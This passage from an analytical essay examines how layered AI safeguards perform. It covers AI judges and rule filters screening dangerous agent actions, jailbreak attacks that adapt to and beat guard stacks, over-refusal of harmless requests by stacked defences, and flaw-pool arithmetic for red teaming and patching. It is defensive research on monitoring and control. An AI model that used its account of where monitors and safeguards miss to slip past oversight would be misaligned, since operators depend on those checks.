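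Yang converts such results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning how many independent layers would have let through the same share of dangerous actions. If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g*, they let through *g*ⁿ together. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate *P* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*.

If the layers have different miss rates, *g* is the geometric mean of those rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the two judges, *g* is 0.105 and *P* is 0.052, so they are worth about 1.3 independent layers. For the rules and the judge, *g* is 0.119 and *P* is 0.0125, so they are worth about 2.1.

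Two layers can score above 1 even if the weaker one adds nothing. In the earlier example of layers that miss 10% and 2% of attacks, complete overlap gives a score of 1.26. Yang therefore reports each measured score alongside the score that complete overlap would produce.

The results above count an action sent to a human as caught. When Yang counted it as missed, pairs of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, where complete overlap would have given 1.02 to 1.17. The rules paired with a judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together scored only 1.65 and missed 19 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding the rules cut the number missed to two.

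That is a large gain from a simple layer, but it doesn't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Each of these rule-and-judge pairs had only 7 to 14 joint misses, too few to rule out a moderate link between their failures. Yang's formal tests did not establish independence either.

Buying judges from different companies made little difference. Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 431 of the dangerous actions, and its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap in a panel of nine AI judges on a different task. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if they erred independently. With an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, *k* judges are worth

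*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.18. However many judges joined the panel, at that correlation they would never be worth more than about 2.6 votes. The panel votes, so its result isn't directly comparable with Yang's, but both suggest that chat models tend to misjudge the same cases.

### A layer's own score and what it adds

Developers usually report how well a safeguard performs by itself. Yang compared each layer's performance alone with how many dangerous actions it caught after three judges had missed them. Yang did this for each of the four possible groups of three judges. As before, an action sent to a human counts as missed.

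| Added layer | Missed by the layer alone | Extra actions caught, average per group |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 21.5 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 21.5 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 5.5 |
| A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 2.3 |

The rules and a fourth judge have almost the same miss rate, but the rules add about four times as much to the stack. The extra cloud rules lowered the rule layer's own miss rate by 20% but added nothing to the stack, because the judges were already catching the additional dangerous actions they caught. The cloud rules would be useful as a backup if the judges went offline, but a company that bought them for the 20% improvement would see no change while the judges were running.

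The crude list misses more than five-sixths of dangerous actions but still catches a few that three judges let through.

A layer also has to catch enough attacks for its independence to matter. The rules' developers had already used two of Yang's three collections of actions to tune or repair the rules, which missed about 6% of attacks in those two. On the third collection, which covers cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 53%. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are completely independent. On this collection, a stack of rules and a judge was clearly better than a pair of judges in at most one of 12 comparisons.

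Yang also ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky commands that another research team collected. Every layer missed most of them, and the rules' misses were only about halfway between overlapping completely with the judges' misses and being independent of them. An operator therefore cannot assume that the score of about 2 for rules and a judge will hold for a different system.

Single-layer scores also changed a lot between model versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But the pattern of overlap stayed much the same when Yang used the older versions. An operator can test the wrong version without noticing. Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had meant for Opus 5, and in most cases the switch was visible only in the log.

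### When does asking a human count as a catch?

The OpenAI judge, GPT-5.5, sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, far more than any other layer did. Yang lists five conclusions that depended on how these referrals were scored.

| Conclusion about GPT-5.5 or the stacks containing it | Asking a human counts as a catch | Asking a human counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
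| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra actions it catches when it joins the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Its pairs with other judges, in equivalent layers | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang calls all five changes reversals, although in the last two the gain only shrinks. Counting a question to a human as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better in every case. It seemed by far the most accurate judge under that rule, but was an ordinary one under the stricter rule.

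The right way to score these answers depends on what the human does next. If reviewers stop a share *h* of the dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 sends them, its effective miss rate is 1.4% + 8.4% × (1 − *h*). That rate is 5.6% if reviewers stop half of the actions, and 9.8% if nobody reads the messages and the actions go ahead. Yang had no data on reviewers, so *h* is unknown, but it would probably fall if a reviewer received hundreds of these questions a day.

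### What happens when developers switch a layer off

Switching a layer off and repeating the test, the obvious way to measure the layer's marginal value, can change more than that layer. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show how much the result can change in a gateway their own group built to protect AI agents from hidden instructions.

The gateway settles clear cases with lightweight checks and sends borderline ones to an AI classifier. It blocks any that remain unresolved. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran the gateway on 25,000 prompts with the classifier switched off in several ways. This changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what the gateway then did with the borderline cases.

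They then left the classifier in place but made it give the same answer every time. This showed that the classifier's answers could change the gateway's decision on at most 152 prompts, all of them attacks. The classifier labeled 1,342 borderline prompts harmless, and the gateway still blocked all but 12 of them, so replacing the classifier with a much stronger one made almost no difference.

This problem extends beyond one gateway's test. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences, 16 of which had evaluations that removed or isolated parts to measure what they contributed. Only one fully explained what happened to the inputs that the missing part would have handled. Before deciding whether to improve a layer, an operator should check how many final decisions that layer can still change.

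### Seven safeguards under attack

Yang's actions came from a fixed list, and nobody revised them after seeing which ones the gate caught. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used automated attacks that adapted to the defences. They added safeguards to two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and tried to make the models comply with 100 harmful requests.

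Their seven safeguards were:

- a guard model, which is a separate AI model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers
- two detectors that read the protected model's internal activity
- two filters that look for unusual text
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that compares the model's answers to several altered copies of a request.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people easily confuse:

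- **Shared weak spots** are harmful requests that an attacker can get past each safeguard when it attacks them separately and adapts to each one.
- **Failure on the same input** means that one particular prompt gets past both safeguards. The joint miss formula describes this case.
- **The result against the assembled stack** is how often an attacker succeeds when it attacks all the layers together.

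Two safeguards can share a weak spot without failing on the same input. An attacker might get the same harmful request past each one with a different prompt, which the other safeguard would have stopped. So neither a shared weak spot nor good scores for each safeguard alone show whether the stack is strong.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards that clearly shared more weak spots than two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguards. Excluding the guard model, correlations between the safeguards' weak spots ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, while the undefended runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easier to get past the model than others, and this explained about 71% of the overlap.

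In the next test, every safeguard faced the same 800 attack prompts. Four of the seven blocked only 0, 0, 7 and 30 of them. The two that blocked none had a correlation of 1 with each other, because both left the model exactly as vulnerable as before. A high correlation can therefore mean that neither safeguard is working. An operator can check for this by running the same prompts with no safeguards.

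A detector can also block many prompts while adding little protection. On Llama-2, one detector blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but almost all of those would have failed without it, so its marginal value was close to zero.

### What the assembled stacks let through

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted how a stack would perform by counting the requests that had got past every one of its layers when each was tested alone. Then they attacked the whole stack. The table gives the results for Vicuna, where the attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards.

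| Stack | Best layer alone | Predicted for the stack | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Both text filters | 72.0% | 65% | 72.3% |
| Both internal detectors | 72.7% | 67% | 74.7% |
| A detector and the refusal instruction | 73.0% | 67% | 75.7% |
| A text filter and the altered copies | 64.7% | 59% | 65.7% |

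None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack beat its strongest layer by 7.4 percentage points, less than half the predicted 17.4.

Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates would have given a far worse prediction, about 14%. The requests that Vicuna refuses without any added layer already lower each rate, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times.

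Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers. Chance could also explain much of it, because an automated attack doesn't succeed on exactly the same requests each time, and the prediction counts only requests that succeeded in every separate run. Two undefended runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. That seven-point gap is about the same as the gaps for the pairs, even though there are no safeguards to interact. Whatever the cause, combining separate test results made the stacks look safer than they were.

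The seven-layer stack was strong because of its guard model. Attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time against the other six layers, 3.0% against the guard model alone, and 2.3% against all seven layers together. The difference between the last two rates is too small to distinguish from chance.

The tests on Llama-2 had similar results, with lower success rates. The six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with the 1.3% predicted and the 5.3% that its best single layer let through. With the guard model included, none of the 300 attempts succeeded.

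### The best layer depends on the attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second automated attack, which worked differently and made about one-thirtieth as many attempts. On Vicuna, it did better than the first attack against the guard model but worse against every other safeguard. A developer who saw only the first attack's results might conclude that the guard model is the only layer worth having.

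The last column below, calculated from their counts of which requests each attack got through, shows how often at least one of the two attacks succeeded.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Longer attack | Shorter attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% | 76% |

The guard model is worth 71 percentage points against the longer attack, where the refusal instruction is worth nothing. Against the shorter attack, the guard model is worth about 3 points and the refusal instruction about 15. If a team tested only one of these attacks, its choice of attack would determine which layer ranked higher.

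An attacker who can choose either attack gets through the guard model 21% of the time, so the guard model lowers the success rate by about 55 points. That is still a large gain, but a test with only the longer attack would put the remaining risk at a seventh of that 21%. The refusal instruction is again worthless against an attacker who has this choice, because the longer attack gets around it.

A layer's value can also depend on the model it protects. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate simulated safety-critical control rooms. The same set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. This result is a reason to retest a stack after changing the model. It doesn't show that guardrails generally suit one model better, because the benchmark had covered only two of its four planned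 scenarios.

### The price in harmless requests

Every layer that can block an attack can also block a legitimate request. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this on 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

| Safeguards on Vicuna | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six layers | 57% | 82% |
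| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

Adding the other six layers to the guard model raised the share of attacks stopped by less than one percentage point and the share of harmless requests refused by 57 points. At least one layer refused 60% of the harmless requests when tested alone, which would have been the predicted refusal rate for the full stack. The full stack also refused 23 requests that no layer had refused alone, probably because some layers change the text or answers that other layers then check. It refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests.

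Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack and all the harmless ones resemble those in the test. The guard model is then worth using if a successful attack does more than about 250 times as much harm as refusing a harmless request. The other six layers are worth adding only if it does about 80,000 times as much. Most real requests look nothing like attacks, so the true thresholds would be lower, but the six extra layers would still be much harder to justify than the guard model.

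*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested combinations of 15 defences. Among guards that check a model's answers, the best single guard cut successful attacks by 71%, two cut them by 84%, three by 87% and four by 88%. If the four had failed independently, they would have cut successful attacks by roughly 97%.

Luo and Han then tested their recommended stacks on two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 250 harmless requests as a check. Neither model refused any of the harmless requests without added safeguards.

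| Safeguards in the stack | Attack success removed, GPT-5.4 mini | Attack success removed, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% |
| Four | 92.3% | 96.1% | 7.2% to 8.0% |
| Six | 100% | 96.3% | 7.6% to 8.0% |

Going from two safeguards to four looks like a reasonable trade-off on Gemini but a poor one on GPT-5.4 mini, where it lowered attack success by less than two further points and led to over six times as many refusals of harmless requests. Luo and Han selected their attacks using undefended models and didn't adapt them to the defences, so all the stacks may be weaker than these figures suggest.

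The drawbacks of stacking defences can be much smaller still on ordinary traffic. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four stacked defences on an AI agent that remembers past conversations, using only harmless material. The stack caused no detectable loss of accuracy and used 4.5% more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. This is partly because two of the defences never blocked anything. Another withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions, and a check of 50 withheld memories found a good reason in only two cases. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed these errors, because the agent still answered about as well as before.

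### Current judges or a determined attacker, but not both

Yang's findings on layering differ from Alotaibi and Ahmed's partly because they tested different things. Yang measured how often safeguards failed on the same input, using recent AI judges and no adaptive attacker. The rules and a judge both missed seven of the 560 dangerous actions. That 1.3% joint miss rate is the chance that both miss an action from that collection, but an adaptive attacker who found one of the seven could keep using it.

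Alotaibi and Ahmed tested with an adaptive attacker, but the models they protected were weak and old. Most of their layers barely slowed the attack on Vicuna, so the small gains from stacking them may be weak evidence of how much stacking good layers would help. Their guard model was a good layer, but it failed too rarely against the longer attack for them to measure how its failures overlapped with those of other layers.

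Safeguards that stop ordinary attacks can fail when the attacker targets the whole stack. *STACK*, by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, found that a staged attack raised the success rate against one safeguard pipeline from 0% to 71%. To measure how much protection a layer adds against such an attacker, an operator would have to let a red team attack the full stack with the layer and then without it. The team would need the same time and budget for both attempts, and the freedom to change its approach between them.

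## Does fixing one flaw make the next one harder to find?

When a red team gets past a system's safeguards, the developer usually fixes the flaw the team used. But a single attack route can have many flaws. A web page might be able to hijack a coding agent in dozens of ways, and blocking one leaves the others open.

Suppose a route has *n* flaws, any of which lets the attacker in, and the attacker has a 0.3 chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. The attacker fails only if it misses them all, so the risk is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Fixing one flaw lowers the risk by 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹.

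| Flaws in the pool | Risk before | Risk after fixing one | Value of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.9992 | 0.9989 | 0.0003 |

Fixing a flaw lowers the risk about 900 times as much when it is the only flaw as when it is one of 20. A team that fixes 18 of the 20 lowers the risk only from 0.999 to 0.51, and the last two fixes remove the rest. The British government has used similar reasoning. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) report in *Securing AI* that it doesn't disclose flaws in software that is vulnerable by design, because it sees no security benefit in fixing just one of them.

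The value of a fix also depends on how easy the flaws are to find. If the attacker has only a 0.01 chance of finding each of the 20 flaws, the risk is 0.18, and fixing one flaw lowers it by 0.008, close to a twentieth of the total. The first fix is nearly worthless only when the attacker can expect to find several flaws.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

Developers rarely know the size of the pool, but they can estimate it roughly from the number of flaws they find. If a red team also has a 0.3 chance of finding each flaw and it finds six, the pool probably held about 20. Fixing all six leaves about 14 flaws and a risk of 0.993. A long list of fixed flaws can therefore mean that many more remain.

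Two red teams working separately can give a better estimate of how many flaws there are. If one finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, there are roughly *ab*/*c* flaws in total. Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see all at once. If each team finds six flaws and two are the same, there are about 18 in total, and the teams have missed about eight. If five are the same, there are about seven in total, and the teams have probably found nearly all of them.

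This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the method underestimate the total number of flaws.

### Does finding flaws pay?

Software engineers argued about flaw pools long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 2004, Rescorla questioned in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* whether the large effort spent finding and publishing software flaws made anyone safer. If the pool is very large, attackers probably would never have found the particular flaw a researcher reports. Publishing it tells them about it, and many users take months to install the fix.

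Let *p* be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Let *C*_secret be the damage they would do while only they knew about it, and *C*_public the damage after publication. Rescorla's model says that publishing reduces the expected damage only if

*p* (*C*_secret + *C*_public) > *C*_public.

If attackers would do a quarter as much damage in the secret period as after publication, *p* has to be above 0.8. That threshold is high, but it depends heavily on users being slow to install fixes. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, which makes *C*_public much smaller.

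Rescorla then looked for evidence that the number of undiscovered flaws in software was shrinking, using a public database of flaws. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, the rate of new reports did not clearly decline as the product aged. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for the 1999 group. Even with assumptions that favoured a decline, half of the flaws would still have been undiscovered after about two and a half years.

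Rescorla concluded that the data were consistent with a pool of undiscovered flaws that wasn't shrinking at all. But they were also consistent with a moderate decline, since each operating system had only 39 to 111 reported flaws. His argument covered only new examples of known kinds of flaw, and he thought that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile.

Rescorla's calculation assumed that people find flaws in random order. Simon (2004) objected in a reply on a cryptography mailing list, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that the flaws he had found were often ones that others were likely to find too. If he was right, a fix removes a flaw that attackers had an above-average chance of finding, so it is worth more than Rescorla's model implies.

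### What happened in OpenBSD

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* found clearer signs that the pool of undiscovered flaws was shrinking in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. The study traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them. Eighty-seven were already present when that period began, and reports of these fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

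The statistical model estimated that one older flaw was reported every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end. This suggests that fixing dozens of flaws roughly doubled the time it took to find the next one.

The number of flaws left is much less certain. The model's estimate was that people had found 67.6% of the older flaws, which would leave about 42. If all flaws were equally easy to find and people searched equally hard throughout, the same fall in the reporting rate would imply that about 77 were left. Ozment and Schechter found that simpler models like this fitted their data poorly, but only one of the seven models they tried fitted acceptably.

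They also couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Fewer reports could mean fewer flaws, fewer searchers or less skilled searchers. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 flaw reports for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and found that the number of people contributing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of fixes therefore partly reflects how many people are working on them.

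Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*. Both products became more secure with age, but newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, according to eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox*. So at least one flaw from around the start of the original study survived more than two decades of searching, even though fewer flaws probably remained by then.

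### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A fix prevents an attack only if the attacker would have found and used that flaw. Researchers have tried to estimate how often attackers would by measuring how often separate people find the same flaw. The think tank RAND studied a private collection of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found 0.87% of such flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

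Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap in a set of over 2,600 flaws. More than one party had independently discovered 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. In both, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

These figures measure different things, and neither gives the chance that an attacker would have found a particular flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's collection was small and possibly unrepresentative. The collection also recorded when flaws became public, so it missed attackers who found one and kept quiet. Ozment's dissertation reports strong anecdotal evidence that people working separately find the same flaws.

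The older rates of two searchers finding the same flaw are probably too low now that AI can do the searching. People who read the same program may concentrate on different parts of it, but companies that run the same AI model over the whole program are likely to find many of the same flaws, and so are attackers with a similar model. This makes each fix more urgent, because an attacker is now more likely to find a flaw that the developer leaves open.

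### Incomplete fixes and whole classes of flaws

Sometimes a fix stops one version of an attack while a slightly different version still works. In open-source software, about 7% of security fixes have been incomplete, and nearly 5% have caused other problems.

An incomplete fix can help attackers by showing them where to look. Suppose a published fix has a 7% chance of leaving part of the flaw open, and attackers who study the fix then find the remaining part 90% of the time. The risk from that flaw after the fix is 7% × 90%, or 6.3%. This is a large improvement if the original risk was 30%, but slightly worse than doing nothing if it was 5%.

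Developers can avoid some of this by removing a whole class of flaws. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) describes several reports of escapes from Firefox's sandbox that used the same kind of weakness. Mozilla changed the browser's design to block that kind of attack by default, instead of fixing the flaws one by one. When AI models later searched Firefox for flaws, the logs showed many attempts of this kind, which the new design stopped.

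Suppose that 15 of the 20 flaws in the earlier pool belong to one class. Removing the class lowers the risk from 0.999 to 0.83, a drop of 0.17, whereas fixing a single flaw lowers it by 0.0003. After the class is removed, fixing one of the five remaining flaws lowers the risk by 0.07, about 200 times as much as before. A class fix can also cover flaws that nobody has found yet, and new ones of the same kind that programmers add later.

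When an attacker needs one flaw from each of two layers, it makes sense to start with the layer that has fewer flaws. Mozilla says that a single serious flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because websites run in separate sandboxes. An attacker generally has to combine a flaw in the code that displays a page with one that lets them break out of the sandbox. If there are 20 of the first kind and two of the second, the risk is 0.999 × 0.51, or about 0.51. Fixing one of the two sandbox flaws lowers it by 0.21, while fixing one of the 20 display flaws lowers it by only 0.0002.

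### Can AI empty the pool?

In 2026, AI models began finding software flaws at a rate few developers had experienced. Firefox is a useful example because several models searched it within a few months.

| Model | Firefox flaws found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22, fixed in Firefox 148 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 271, fixed in Firefox 150 in April, including 180 that Mozilla rated high severity |
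| GPT-6 Cyber | 81 of high severity, reported by November |

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years, although people had been searching for flaws by hand and with automated tests all that time. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that the defects are finite and that developers can finally find them all. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and no kind of flaw that humans can find but the model can't.

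The later discoveries are a reason for doubt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that nobody had known about the 81 flaws before OpenAI's model found them. It didn't say how many were in old code, where Mythos Preview had missed them, and how many Firefox's developers had introduced since April.

The drop from 180 high-severity flaws to 81 doesn't show that the pool was shrinking either, because the two searches used different models and perhaps very different amounts of computing. To find out, Mozilla could run the same model on the same old code with the same budget and count the flaws it finds. It could also run GPT-6 Cyber on the version of Firefox from before the April fixes and use the overlap with Mythos Preview's 271 flaws to estimate roughly how many there were in total.

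A more capable attacker can still find flaws after a weaker one has run out. If Mythos Preview finds nothing more in Firefox, attackers with weaker tools probably won't find much either, but a better model still might. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to clear out the obvious flaws first and leave the subtle ones. He says the main unknowns include how many flaws there are and whether AI can find the subtle ones.

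Suppose a program has five obvious flaws, each with a 0.3 chance of discovery, and 50 subtle ones, each with a 0.01 chance. The total risk is 0.90. Fixing the five obvious flaws lowers it to 0.39, but fixing one subtle flaw after that lowers it by only 0.006. At this point, a developer could see new discoveries almost stop and still face a substantial risk.

New code can add flaws even if the developer finds every old one. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a month, and the developer then finds and fixes a certain share of all the flaws present.

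| Share found and fixed each month | Flaws left once the pool is stable | Risk if the attacker finds each with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | almost 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.97 |
| 90% | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Better searching can therefore nearly empty a pool of flaws, but only if it is thorough and continuous. Mozilla plans to scan new code as programmers add it, which would stop some flaws from entering the pool. It also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that flaws might then appear as fast as AI finds them.

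### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

For many developers, fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, reports that the Firefox team spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. 凤凰网科技's *AI发现了互联网隐藏多年的漏洞，修复它们的人快忙不过来了* (2026) reports that Microsoft issued 1,461 patches in October, more than the 1,247 it issued in all of 2025. The same article reports that Google fixed 1,072 flaws in Chrome in June, but 何 gives 429.

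Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. In the same month, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, which suggested that rushed fixes were breaking systems. If a fix takes a service offline, that loss counts against the fix's value.

These totals don't show whether software is becoming safer, because they rise both when AI gets better at finding old flaws and when programmers write more faulty code. They are also a poor measure of what attackers can find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that a developer knows about but hasn't fixed.

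Fixing every software flaw wouldn't stop every attack either. Schneier expects attackers to turn to routes that don't need one, such as deceiving employees or stealing passwords. In the three-route system, this would be like fixing every flaw behind route A while route B stays open.

### How much effort do AI safeguards withstand?

Red teams that test AI safeguards can measure search effort directly, in attempts or hours per success. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants needed about 12 attempts per success against the most vulnerable model and about 200 against the most resistant one. But if they had spread their attempts evenly across the models, they would still have hijacked the most resistant one about a hundred times.

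A hundred successful attacks may mean that participants used one flaw repeatedly with small changes, or that they found many unrelated flaws. Ozment and Schechter had a similar problem, so they counted closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one. An AI developer could similarly group successful attacks by checking whether a single change to the system stops several of them.

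Retesting old attacks on a new model mostly shows whether the developer has dealt with those attacks. In CAISI's tests, the best new attack worked far more often than the best existing one. Anyone who had run only the existing attacks would have thought there were almost no flaws left to find.

Repeated attempts by a capable attacker are more informative. In the Gray Swan test, Claude Opus 5 was harder to beat within 15 attempts than Opus 4.8, but the test did not measure how either would fare against someone with thousands of attempts.

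### What a longer search shows

Suppose experts needed, on average, one hour to get past an old model's safeguards and 40 hours to get past a new model's. If they are equally likely to succeed in any hour, an attacker with *h* hours succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*h*/40) against the new model. An attacker with ten hours, who was almost certain to beat the old model, now succeeds 22% of the time. This would be a valuable improvement against attackers who give up after a day or two.

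An attacker with 1,000 hours would still be almost certain to succeed. Twenty people who each spent ten hours and shared what they found would have a combined 99% chance. Someone ten times as fast as the experts would need four hours on average. An attacker who runs many copies of an AI model could do 1,000 hours of searching in a day. Once somebody publishes a working attack, everyone else can skip the search until the developer fixes the flaw.

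The effect of the next fix could also vary widely for the same 40-hour search. If *n* flaws are equally easy to find, the average time to find the first is the average time to find one particular flaw, divided by *n*. The search may take 40 times as long because the developer has reduced the number of flaws from 40 to one, in which case the next fix closes the route. Or all 40 flaws may remain, but each takes 40 times as long to find, in which case the next fix would lengthen the search only from 40 hours to about 41.

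Developers can tell these cases apart by fixing the flaw and having an equally skilled red team search again. If the search takes about as long as before, many flaws probably remain. If it takes much longer, there may be few left, or the first flaw may have been unusually easy to find.

If a red team finds no flaw, its search gives only a lower limit on the average time needed to find one. After 40 hours without success, that average could still be as low as about 13 hours, at 95% confidence. The limit also applies only to the methods the team tried. For instance, the staged attack by McKenzie and colleagues usually beat a pipeline that had stopped every ordinary attack.

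### Why learned behaviour is harder to fix than code

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but an AI model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is rarely a single line to correct. Lohn and Hoffman expected fixes for AI models to be slower, more expensive and less complete than ordinary software patches.

The main example is that small changes to a picture can fool image-recognition systems. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness used additional training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attackers could still fool it more than half the time. In another case, OpenAI found an error that affected GPT-3 but decided that correcting it wasn't worth the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining.

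A fix can also make a different attack easier. Lohn and Hoffman describe a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from an image-recognition system but may make it easier to cause the system to detect a tank that isn't there. Suppose that retraining lowers an attacker's chance of finding a route's only flaw from 0.3 to 0.1 but creates a new flaw that the attacker has a 0.2 chance of finding. If those chances are independent, the chance of finding at least one flaw falls only from 0.30 to 0.28, although a test of the original flaw alone would show a two-thirds reduction.

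Companies often train their own versions of a shared model, and these are even harder to fix. One version may have a flaw that the others lack, and a fix that works on the shared model may not work on every version. Developers can avoid some of these problems by adding a separate filter, which they can update without retraining the model. But if the filter is also an AI model, its mistakes are just as hard to correct.

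These examples are from 2022, and developers have since become better at changing how models behave. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 misused outside resources far less often than Mythos 5 across many kinds of sandbox. This suggests that training can make a whole class of failures less common, even if it can't remove a single example cleanly.

In a large pool, making every flaw harder to find can reduce the risk more than removing one flaw. With five flaws, lowering the chance of finding each from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts the risk by 0.16, more than twice as much as removing one completely. With 20 flaws, the same change cuts the risk by only 0.011, but that is still over 30 times as much as removing one. To find out whether retraining has made the other flaws harder to find, a developer has to test the model with attacks that weren't in the training data, including new ones that a red team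 develops after the fix.

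## How much can a safety case claim for one fix?

After closing a route, a developer still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework divides this decision into steps. The developer describes the system and where it will run, names the outcomes it considers unacceptable, and defends its assumptions about how people will use the system. It then assesses the risk from each part of the system, and finally from all the parts acting together.

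When there are several attack routes, the developer has to list them, argue that each is low-risk, and argue that the list is complete. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that could show a route is low-risk. Three are about the AI system and its safeguards: the system is unable to cause the harm, the safeguards would prevent it, or the system is trustworthy enough not to try. For very advanced systems, the developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. Closing a route usually strengthens only the argument about that route and rarely helps to show that the list is complete.

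### A risk limit of 0.10

Suppose a company may run the three-route system only if the risk is at most 0.10, and suppose the attacker makes a single attempt on the best open route.

| Routes closed | Risk | Reduction from the latest fix | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | | No |
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | No |
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |

Closing A removes a third of the risk, but the company still can't run the system. The safety case passes only once B is closed too. If the company had closed B first, that fix would have seemed worthless, and closing A would have made the case pass. A pass-or-fail rule therefore credits only the last fix, even though the case needs both.

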